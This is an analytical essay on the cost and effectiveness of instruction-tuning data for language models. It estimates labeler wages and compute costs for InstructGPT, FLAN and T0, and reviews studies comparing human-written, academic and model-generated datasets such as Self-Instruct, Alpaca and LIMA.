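The first InstructGPT model matters most for the question of timing, and it needed no rankings. Labelers wrote 12,845 demonstrations for their own prompts. Even if OpenAI had all of these by January 2021, writing them took about 2,100 hours and cost $32,000 on the same assumptions. Doubling that to allow for making up the prompts gives $64,000. Later that year, OpenAI agreed to pay about three times as much for labels to train a toxicity filter, so labelers' wages seem unlikely to have delayed the first model. Researchers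 who knew how to run such a project may have been scarcer than the money to pay labelers.

### Templates and task definitions

The same method works for the academic datasets, but the right hourly rate is less obvious. Some contributors were unpaid volunteers who wrote templates in exchange for co-authorship, and others were well-paid researchers at Google. The next table uses two hourly rates, $15 to match OpenAI's labelers and $150 for an experienced researcher.

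| New work | Number | Time for each | Hours | At $15 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN templates | 620 | 20 minutes (assumed) | 207 | $3,100 | $31,000 |
| T0 templates, whole pool | 2,073 | 20 minutes (assumed) | 691 | $10,400 | $104,000 |
| Natural Instructions tasks | 61 | 6 to 34 hours (reported) | 366 to 2,074 | $5,500 to $31,000 | $55,000 to $311,000 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions tasks | 1,616 | 4 hours (assumed) | 6,464 | $97,000 | $970,000 |
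| InstructGPT demonstrations and rankings | 65,472 | 10 minutes (assumed) | 10,912 | $164,000 | |

If each template took twenty minutes, including time to read the dataset and check the template against real records, one person could have written all of FLAN's templates in five or six weeks. At the same rate, the roughly 310 templates in T0's main training mixture would have taken about 100 hours.

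The estimate of four hours per task definition is the least certain figure in the table. Super-NaturalInstructions had a simpler form than Natural Instructions, which should have saved time, but Wang and colleagues put most submissions through several rounds of review. The total would be about 3,200 hours at two hours per task and 9,700 at six. At four, the 88 contributors would have averaged about 73 hours each, or two working weeks over four months, which seems believable for students working toward a publication or a course grade.

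If that is roughly right, unpaid contributors put in more than half as many hours as OpenAI's labelers did. So a university group with little money could gather a comparable amount of labor if it had something other than wages to offer. But authorship would be a poor reward for the repetitive work of ranking outputs for 51,094 prompts, and a paper can't have thousands of authors who each contributed a few dozen rankings.

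### What FLAN's inherited answers would have cost

Templates look cheap because their cost excludes the work of producing the answers. FLAN took at most 30,000 examples from each of its 62 datasets, for a maximum of 1.86 million. Many of the datasets are smaller than that cap, so 1.2 million is a reasonable estimate for the mixture.

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 estimate by Douwe Kiela and colleagues that each example costs $0.50 to $1.00, not counting the design of the task or the interface. At that price, FLAN's examples would have cost between $600,000 and $1.2 million, about 200 to 400 times as much as writing its templates at $15 an hour. Honovich and colleagues also say that a person can write 15 instruction examples in about an hour, which at $15 an hour comes to $1.00 each, the top of Kiela's range.

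This is a very rough price for FLAN's data, for several reasons:

- Kiela and colleagues were writing about a slow kind of annotation, in which people search for examples that a model gets wrong. A worker who writes three sentences about a photo caption in three minutes costs $0.25 per sentence at $15 an hour.
- Nobody paid annotators for some of the answers, such as star ratings.
- Other answers would cost far more than a dollar to commission. Eight of the datasets consist of translations, and a professional translator would charge more than that for a long sentence.
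- The original teams paid for entire datasets, not just the part that FLAN used. The 30,000 pairs from SNLI would cost $15,000 at $0.50 each, but all 570,000 would cost $285,000.

The estimate also covers more data than a model may need. About 48,000 examples would have been enough for Tk-Instruct, and they would cost $24,000 to $48,000 at Kiela's rate. A group starting from scratch could have aimed for that smaller number, though it would still have had to write the task definitions.

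FLAN's researchers paid none of this because they reused answers from existing datasets. That saved them several times the estimated wages of OpenAI's labelers, and anyone who could download the datasets could make the same saving.

### How the cost of data compares with the cost of training

OpenAI reports computation in petaflop/s-days, while the FLAN and T0 papers give hours on TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. None gives a price. The dollar figures below assume that a TPU core rents for $1 an hour. For OpenAI's runs, they assume a graphics processor that sustains 30 trillion operations per second and rents for $1.50 an hour. One petaflop/s-day would then take about 33 processors for a day, or 800 processor-hours, and cost $1,200. These rental rates are in line with cloud prices around 2020, but large customers negotiate their own prices.

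| Training run | Reported computation | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original training | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | $4.4 million |
| InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | $5,900 |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | 60 petaflop/s-days | $72,000 |
| T5, original training (11 billion parameters) | 528 hours on 1,024 TPU cores | $541,000 |
| T0, one run | 27 hours on 512 TPU cores | $13,800 |
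| T0, all runs | 270 hours on 512 TPU cores | $138,000 |
| FLAN, one model | 60 hours on 128 TPU cores | $7,700 |

The hours for T0 and T5 come from an appendix on carbon emissions in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T0 started from Google's T5 model, and one training run of T0 used about 2.6% as many core-hours as T5's original training.

Wei and colleagues trained FLAN for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 246 million tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so FLAN's 137 billion parameters would have required about 2.3 petaflop/s-days. That is about half of what OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning, so the two groups needed similar amounts of computation to teach a large base model to follow instructions.

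At these prices, writing the demonstrations for InstructGPT cost about six times as much as training on them ($36,000 versus $5,900). For the whole project, labelers cost $164,000 and the two final training runs cost $78,000. That second comparison depends heavily on the assumptions, since labor and training would cost about the same if a petaflop/s-day cost $2,500 instead of $1,200.

Final runs are also only part of the computation. T0's researchers used ten times as much computation for all their runs as for a single one. Wei and colleagues trained separate FLAN models for their seven main kinds of held-out task, and those models alone would have cost about $54,000. If OpenAI's experiments also used ten times as much computation as its final runs, they cost about $780,000, far more than the estimated $164,000 for labelers. Neither wages nor computation was clearly the larger expense.

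Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the cost of making a model follow its users' intentions is "modest relative to pretraining", but their figures cover only computation. Including the labelers' estimated wages raises the total from less than 2% of the cost of GPT-3's original training to between 5% and 6%. With the full-time year from the earlier table and two researchers' time, it reaches almost 40%. That is still less than the base model cost to train, so their conclusion holds, but labor accounts for most of the added cost.

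Google's TPU Research Cloud program donated the computing time for BigScience's main T0 training runs, and a French public supercomputer ran most of the evaluations. T0's researchers expected that "dozens of organizations worldwide" could repeat their work and named money as the main barrier. They presumably meant the cost of computation, since they had already published the templates. For a group that wanted to train its own large base model first, the estimated $541,000 for T5 or $4.4 million for GPT-3 would have been a much greater obstacle than paying people to write instructions.

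### What it would cost to write a base model's training text

A base model also learns from human writing, which labs mostly collected from the internet without paying for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write this text from scratch. It assumes that they write 30 words a minute, with no time to think or edit, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

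They chose these numbers to underestimate the cost. By this method, writing an academic paper costs $11 and writing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560, though its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. Even so, writing the training text for the 64 language models they studied would generally have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model. For GPT-4, the ratio was about 300.

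GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words. By the same method, writing that many words would take 125 million hours and cost about $480 million, roughly 110 times the estimated price of the computation. Writing InstructGPT's 470,000 words of demonstrations would take 260 hours and cost $1,000.

The second figure is far below the 2,400 hours and $36,000 estimated earlier because labelers spent most of their time reading prompts and deciding what to say. At ten minutes for an average answer of 32 words, they wrote about three words a minute. If GPT-3's training text had been written at that pace, it would have cost ten times as much.

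Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate to argue that AI companies should pay the people whose writing they train on. Of the ten companies they examined, three would owe more than a year's revenue even at these low rates. They also describe the opposing view that a model learns from text much as a programmer learns from a blog post, and that nobody expects the programmer to share a later raise with the blogger.

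Whichever side is right about payment, this cost did not delay instruction-following models, because labs didn't have to pay it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words that cost it almost nothing, and it had to pay people for fewer than half a million words of demonstrations, plus the rankings. Commissioning even a thousandth of GPT-3's training text at $3.85 an hour would have cost about $480,000, nearly three times the estimated wages for InstructGPT.

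### What experts earn for the same kind of work in 2026

Pay for training data has risen sharply since then, mainly because companies now want people with professional knowledge. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's page for December 5, 2026, gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical pay between $35 and $150. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

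Platforms advertise very different rates for similar work. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI, the best-paying platform, and $24 at the worst-paying one. These rates give little indication of how many hours of work a person gets.

The workforce has grown even faster than the pay. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including doctors, lawyers and cooks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Some write scoring guides, which companies use to train models and grade the models' answers. If each person worked ten hours a week at $50 an hour, Mercor's contractors would earn $15 million a week, about 90 times the estimated wages for all of InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings.

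InstructGPT took an estimated 10,900 hours of human labor. At the current median pay of $50 an hour, that labor would cost about $546,000. With attorneys at $400 an hour, it would cost $4.4 million, as much as the estimated cost of the computation for GPT-3's original training.

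## How the datasets compared on requests from real users

OpenAI trained GPT-3 separately on academic data from FLAN, on academic data from T0, and on its own set of about 13,000 demonstrations. On customers' requests, the FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3 but worse than the version trained on OpenAI's demonstrations. Other groups later found a similar gap with different judges and requests. Some of their experiments also separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the answers, which OpenAI's test could not do.

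### OpenAI's test of FLAN and T0

The published FLAN and T0 models are smaller than GPT-3 and started from other base models. To compare the data alone, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each dataset. They used 1.2 million examples from FLAN. T0++, the version of T0 that draws on the most datasets, has 96 million examples, so they sampled about a million of them.

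The researchers tried two training setups for each dataset and saved versions of the model during training. They used their reward model to score each version's outputs on prompts kept out of training. The scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. The best-scoring version for each dataset had trained on 896,000 examples.

Labelers judged these two models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They rated each output from 1 to 7. Plain GPT-3 got the lowest ratings. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the SFT model did better, and InstructGPT did best. The March 2022 version of the paper also reports how often labelers preferred one model's output to another's:

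| Model (all 175 billion parameters) | Preferred to the SFT model | InstructGPT preferred to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0++ | 26.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| SFT model (GPT-3 trained on demonstrations) | | 73.4% |

Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the SFT model. The difference in average ratings may have been slight, but labelers preferred the SFT model's output about 70% of the time. The version published at NeurIPS keeps the ranking but omits these win rates.

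The margins of error are two to four points, so small differences in the table don't mean much. For example, InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, although labelers gave the SFT model higher ratings.

To find the few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, and they kept the one with the highest reward model score. On customers' requests, nearly 900,000 academic examples helped about as much as those two hours of prompt writing.

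### OpenAI's explanation

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Second, it is hard to build a public dataset that covers the variety of inputs users care about.

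Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not publish win rates for each type of prompt, which would have tested the first. If the first reason is right, the FLAN model should have come close to the SFT model on classification and question answering and lost badly elsewhere. If the two had tied on that 18% of prompts, the FLAN model would have won about 25% of the remaining comparisons, since (29.8 − 0.18 × 50) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 25.4. Readers can't tell whether this happened or whether the FLAN model lost about equally often on every type of prompt.

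### How fair the test was

OpenAI ran the test with its own labelers, reward model and customers, and each could have favored its own data.

The labelers who judged the outputs had also written demonstrations and ranked outputs for training, so they may have preferred the style they had learned to produce. The held-out labelers, who produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the others did. But the published results from these held-out labelers cover only GPT-3 and OpenAI's own models, not the FLAN and T0 versions.

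The reward model is less of a concern. OpenAI also used it to choose the final SFT model, so all three models were selected in a similar way. It was trained mostly on rankings of SFT models' outputs and may have scored terse academic answers poorly, but its scores had leveled off long before the chosen versions, so choosing different versions would probably have changed little. OpenAI did put more effort into tuning its own model, trying five learning rates at the largest size.

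The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, who may have stopped asking for things those models did badly. OpenAI also tested its models on prompts that people had sent to plain GPT-3 and got similar results, but again reported none for FLAN or T0.

Answer length probably mattered less than it might seem. The demonstrations were short too, averaging 43 tokens, compared with about 31 for answers in a later and larger version of FLAN, although the two counts come from different tokenizers. The more important difference is that labelers wrote long answers when a request called for them. A model that responds to a request for a story with one sentence has failed at the task, so a labeler can fairly mark it down for length.

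These problems could account for part of the gap, but a 70% preference is large, especially since the FLAN and T0 models were trained on about 70 times as many different examples.

### What the SFT comparison isolates

InstructGPT's wins over the FLAN and T0 models are weak evidence about the datasets, because InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF. This added labelers' rankings, another 31,000 customer prompts and a training method that optimizes directly for what labelers like. The effect was so large that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger plain GPT-3. OpenAI did not report applying RLHF to the FLAN or T0 model, which might have improved a great deal as well.

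The comparison with the SFT model is much cleaner because all three models started from GPT-3 and learned by reproducing written answers. The SFT model was trained on its 12,725 examples 16 times, or about 204,000 in total, while each academic model was trained on 896,000 without repeats. The SFT model therefore did better with less data and less training.

Contract labelers wrote and answered 89% of the prompts used to train the SFT model, which beat the models trained on academic datasets. They based some of these prompts on waitlist applications. Ouyang and colleagues do not report a version trained without the customers' prompts, so how much those prompts contributed is unknown.

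The comparison also changes prompts and answers together, so it can't show which of the two helped.

### Each dataset did best on its own kind of test

Tk-Instruct had beaten InstructGPT on a benchmark built from the same collection as Tk-Instruct's training data, but the two models had different base models. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, removed this difference by fine-tuning copies of the largest GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. They trained one copy on 50,000 examples from T0's data, one on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and one on about 82,000 that GPT-3 had generated from 175 tasks written by the researchers and their colleagues. They compared these with the first version of InstructGPT then on sale, which they describe as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

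On the 119 test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, with only a task definition in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own generated data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT, first version | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |

The researchers then wrote 252 requests like those a user might make, on topics such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Those who wrote the requests graded the answers on a four-level scale. This time the copy trained on Super-NaturalInstructions and the copy trained on T0's data both did far worse than the copy trained on generated data. InstructGPT did better than all three, giving about 5 percentage points more acceptable answers than the copy trained on generated data.

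This result supports OpenAI's without relying on OpenAI's labelers or customers. It has its own bias because largely the same group wrote the 175 starting tasks and the 252 test requests, but that doesn't explain why InstructGPT also beat the two copies trained on academic datasets.

Training on demonstrations lowered scores on academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and the SFT model without examples in the prompt. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, GPT-3 scored 64 and the SFT model scored 58. On DROP, a similar test that often requires arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 28 and the SFT model scored 16. The researchers suggested that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both demonstrations and academic tasks.

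### Twelve datasets on one base model

A larger comparison became possible in 2023, after Meta released its LLaMA base models to researchers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of twelve instruction datasets. The table gives the average answer length in tokens, the percentage of correct answers on a knowledge test and a school mathematics test, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

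| Training data | Source | Answer length | Knowledge | Math | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 42.3 | 14.5 | |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Academic datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 5.0% |
| CoT | Academic datasets, with reasoning steps | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | An OpenAI model | 24 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 8.4% |
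| Dolly | People, from scratch | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 13.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 68 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 15.8% |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | People, from scratch | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Alpaca's prompts, GPT-4's answers | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Users' prompts, chatbots' answers | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

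Models trained on the two broad academic collections did best on the knowledge test and worst on open-ended requests. Those trained on ShareGPT, the only dataset built on what users had typed, did best on open-ended requests and nearly as well as the academic-data models on the knowledge test.

The last column partly reflects GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The three datasets with the longest answers took the top three places, and across the models the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues also asked 18 researchers and students to judge some of the models. These judges found answers from a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data acceptable more often than those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on chatbots' answers, although GPT-4 rated the smaller model higher.

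The choice of test requests also gave some datasets an advantage. Of the 805 requests, 188 came from the Open Assistant project and 252 from the Self-Instruct project. The advantage can't have been decisive, because the model trained on Self-Instruct data won only 5% of the time.

Datasets written by people didn't always produce good models. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant from scratch, but the model trained on Open Assistant won more than four times as often as the one trained on Dolly. The Open Assistant dataset has answers more than twice as long, and more than twice as many conversations as Dolly has examples.

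Wang and colleagues also tried the mixture OpenAI had suggested. When they combined Open Assistant and Dolly with Flan V2 and CoT, the model scored 50.2 on knowledge and 38.5 on math, far better than with Open Assistant alone, but its win rate on open-ended requests fell from 58% to 35%. Adding three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models and other chatbots raised the win rate to 56.5% and gave the best average across all the tests. The academic data was useful, but the model also needed many examples of full answers.

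### Better answers to the same prompts

Of the twelve datasets, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca come close to a controlled experiment on the effect of answers, because they share 52,002 prompts written by an OpenAI model. The same model wrote Alpaca's answers, while GPT-4 wrote GPT4-Alpaca's. The win rate rose from 21.9% with Alpaca to 63.1% with GPT4-Alpaca, even though the prompts were no more realistic. GPT-4 was also the judge, and its answers were two and a half times as long, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

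Human judges saw a similar improvement. Wang and colleagues had spot-checked their generated data and found that only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. They used a later version of InstructGPT to write new answers to the same prompts and retrained GPT-3 on them. On the 252 user-style requests, this model did about 10 percentage points better than the one trained on the original answers.

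The SFT model's win over FLAN may be largely due to the complete replies that OpenAI's labelers could write. In 2020 no model could produce such replies reliably, so a group that wanted better answers had to pay people or find volunteers to write them.

### Human-written and model-written prompts

To measure the effect of the prompts alone, researchers have to keep the source of the answers fixed. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025), using the first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of visitors' conversations with 25 chatbots. After removing toxic conversations and duplicates, they had about 454,000 prompts. They discarded the chatbots' replies and had a newer model, either Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B, answer every prompt.

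Ma and colleagues compared them mainly with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes the prompts as well as the replies. To produce each prompt, an instruction-tuned model received only the marker that opens a user's turn and continued by making up a user's message. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and had GPT-4 score its replies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations.

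| Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The original chatbots (best reply) | All | 4.15 |
| Users | Llama 3.1 405B | All | 6.82 |
| A model | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 |
| Users | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 |
| A model | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 |
| Users | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 |

Switching to users' prompts raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 points when the answering model and the number of examples stayed the same. Keeping the prompts and switching to newer answers raised scores by about 2.7 points.

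Answers may not matter four times as much as prompts in other comparisons. The original replies came from a mixture of 2023 chatbots, some of them weak, so there was a lot of room to improve. Magpie's prompts came from models that had learned from people's conversations, so they imitated real prompts fairly well. Selection may also have helped the users' prompts, because Ma and colleagues could choose the 49,052 highest-scoring examples from more than 450,000.

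Users' prompts did not do better with every base model. With OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, a Magpie dataset scored 6.85 and the best dataset with users' prompts scored 6.49. The Magpie dataset contained longer conversations, while Ma and colleagues had used only users' first messages. On the first reply in each test conversation, users' prompts still scored higher, at 7.50 compared with 7.16.

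People's prompts also remained largely useful after translation. Ma and colleagues machine-translated theirs into Japanese and had Gemma 2 answer them. Four of the five base models they trained on these prompts and answers beat the official instruction-tuned versions on a Japanese test. A group could therefore use requests written in another language, although the resulting models remained weak on questions about Japanese culture.

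None of these experiments trains a model on academic prompts with newly written answers and then tests it on users' requests, though that comparison would be the most useful for explaining OpenAI's result. The OpenOrca dataset, which pairs FLAN's prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could be used for it. Ma and colleagues list OpenOrca but did not train on it.

Model-written data has continued to improve. *HSS-Synth* (2026) describes synthetic instructions and answers for the humanities and social sciences, and compares 230,000 of these examples with 14 open datasets by fine-tuning three base models. For one of the three, Qwen3-8B, training on the synthetic data gave the best average over 16 benchmarks, and the resulting model nearly matched the official instruction-tuned version. This shows that a dataset can be competitive without users' prompts, but not that invented prompts are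 better, because the datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts.

Researchers have also revived the template method, this time making the templates from users' requests. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected about 21.5 million queries from chatbot logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction datasets. A model turned some 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with blanks. A question about removing red wine from a wool rug, for example, could become a template about removing any stain from any material. Another model filled the blanks from a matching web document and took at least 80% of the answer's text from it.

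Patel and colleagues trained models from scratch on this data and on several alternatives, including one whose instructions came from a model trained on academic question-answering datasets. Each comparison used the same source documents and the same number of tokens. The data built from users' queries did best on three benchmarks that track human judgments of answers. Other parts of the method, such as a filter that removed poor answers, could explain some of the difference. The pool of queries also included FLAN's own prompts.

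## Whether cheaper data could have done the job earlier

Between December 2022 and April 2023, several groups built instruction datasets for much less than OpenAI probably paid its labelers, or without paying wages. If a group could have made one of these datasets in 2020, the cost of human data wasn't what held back instruction-following models. But some of the datasets contain output from models that OpenAI had already trained on its labelers' work, and researchers tested others only on base models that did not exist in 2020. Self-Instruct has neither problem, so it is the strongest evidence that cheaper data could have worked earlier.

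### Tasks that GPT-3 wrote for itself

For Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues had the original GPT-3, before any instruction tuning, write tasks and answers. People wrote only the 175 starting tasks, each with one worked example, without consulting existing datasets. These tasks included turning down a job offer by email and sorting a list of numbers.

A program then took GPT-3 through a loop of four steps:

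1. The program showed GPT-3 a numbered list of eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, under the words "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continued the list.
2. GPT-3 labeled each new instruction as a classification task or not, after seeing 31 labeled examples.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction, again after seeing worked examples. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to fit. In the usual order, its inputs tended to have the same answer. For a task about finding grammar errors, for example, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
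4. The program removed instructions that closely resembled ones already in the pool or that mentioned images or graphs. It also removed duplicates, inputs with conflicting answers, and answers that repeated the input. The remaining tasks joined the pool for the next round.

The first step takes advantage of GPT-3's habit of continuing a request with more requests, which had made it a poor assistant.

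The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it through OpenAI's service cost $338. Honovich and colleagues give a rate of 15 tasks an hour for writing examples. At that rate, the 175 starting tasks would have taken about 12 hours, or $175 at $15 an hour. The total is about $1,100, not counting the time the researchers spent designing the loop.

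The researchers spot-checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited the task, but only 54% of the examples had a valid task, a suitable input and a correct answer.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test by 33 points, almost to InstructGPT's level. A good part of that gain probably came from learning to give one answer and then stop. Untuned GPT-3 scored only 6.8, partly because it repeated itself and failed to stop, while the much smaller T5, also untuned, scored 25.7. The gap of about 5 percentage points between the tuned model and InstructGPT on user-style requests is a better measure of the tuned model's usefulness.

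Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on smaller samples. Training on only the 175 starting tasks gave the worst results on the user-style requests, so the generated data helped. Performance almost leveled off after 16,000 instructions, which would have cost about $180 to generate.

### What Self-Instruct would have needed in 2020

GPT-3 existed by May 2020, and so did few-shot prompting, which the loop relies on throughout. The filters are simple programs that compare pieces of text, so OpenAI could have run the whole procedure that summer. At $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, $600 paid for about 30 million. GPT-3 needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so processing them takes about 0.12 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 4.9 that OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning.

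An outside group would have had a harder time, because it would have had to get off the API's waitlist and OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune GPT-3 until 2021. But the group could have trained a public model such as T5 on text that GPT-3 generated. It could also have afforded the data, which would have cost only $1,800 even at three times the 2022 price.

Before text-davinci-001, the InstructGPT model in this comparison, OpenAI had released another in January 2021. Self-Instruct therefore came close to a model that had already benefited from further work. Nobody seems to have compared Self-Instruct with the January 2021 model, but the gap was probably no larger than with text-davinci-001.

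Self-Instruct would not have produced ChatGPT, however. The answers in its dataset average 19 words, and the second and third versions of InstructGPT clearly beat the model trained on them. In 2020, the method could still have given OpenAI a rough instruction-following model for about the price of a laptop. OpenAI could then have collected customers' instructions to that model and used them to train a better one.

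### Datasets from models that people had already trained

Unnatural Instructions, also from December 2022, looks just as cheap. Honovich and colleagues showed a model three examples at a time, from a set of 15 taken from Super-NaturalInstructions, and had it write a fourth. They collected 68,478 examples at about $0.02 each, or roughly $1,400. The same number of human-written examples would have cost about $34,000 at $0.50 each, their low estimate for human work. Rephrasing the instructions expanded the set to 240,670 examples.

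*Unnatural Instructions* checked 200 of its generated examples and found 56.5% correct, about the same share as for Self-Instruct. It trained T5 on 64,000 of the generated examples and, separately, on 64,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on generated data scored slightly lower on the Super-NaturalInstructions test (51.9 compared with 54.0) but higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills (42.0 compared with 34.6).

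But the model that wrote the data was text-davinci-002, not the original GPT-3. OpenAI later said it had fine-tuned this model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7, according to a summary in a comment on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The $0.02 therefore covers the use of the model, but not what OpenAI had paid those labelers.

Honovich and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They generated 2,000 examples in each of three ways, trained T5 on them, and tested it on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions:

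| Model that wrote the instructions and inputs | Model that wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Someone might have been able to make this dataset in 2020. Untuned GPT-3 was nearly as good as the tuned model at generating tasks. Its answers seemed useless mainly because it didn't stop after the correct answer, which it often gave first, but went on to repeat itself or change the subject.

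Self-Instruct got usable answers from the same GPT-3, probably because it prompted the model differently. Honovich and colleagues gave the model an instruction and an input, followed by the word "Output:". Wang and colleagues first gave it several complete examples, which showed where an answer should end, and their program cut off the text as soon as GPT-3 began a new task. The two projects differ in other ways, including the model they trained, and neither tested this explanation. Honovich and colleagues expected that some processing of the text might fix the problem. The score of 4.1 is therefore weak evidence that usable answers could not have been generated cheaply in 2020.

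The same caution about the source of the data applies to *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which Stanford researchers released in March 2023. They started from Self-Instruct's 175 tasks and used a simpler version of its loop to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the smallest LLaMA model on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

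That test was small, and its result seems to overstate Alpaca's quality, since a larger model trained on Alpaca's data later won only 22% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Alpaca also made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974.

More importantly, text-davinci-003 wrote all the answers in Alpaca's training data. OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF, using labelers' demonstrations and rankings. Taori and colleagues spent $500 to copy the behavior of a model whose labelers had probably earned more than $100,000. Copying was cheap only because OpenAI had already paid for the original. Nobody could have made Alpaca in 2020, since neither text-davinci-003 nor LLaMA existed yet.

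The lack of a strong base model may have held universities back more than the cost of data did. Wang and colleagues and Honovich and colleagues had already published their methods in December 2022. Alpaca appeared three months later, within weeks of LLaMA's release. Taori and colleagues name a strong base model and good data as the two obstacles for a university group, and LLaMA had only just removed the first. The speed with which new models appeared once examples became cheap is therefore weak evidence that the cost of data had been the main obstacle.

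### A thousand chosen examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Meta and several universities, tried using very few but carefully chosen examples. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, without rankings or reinforcement learning.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
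| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style, that of a helpful assistant. They took highly rated questions and their top answers from Stack Exchange, discarding answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question first, which had improved results in early experiments.

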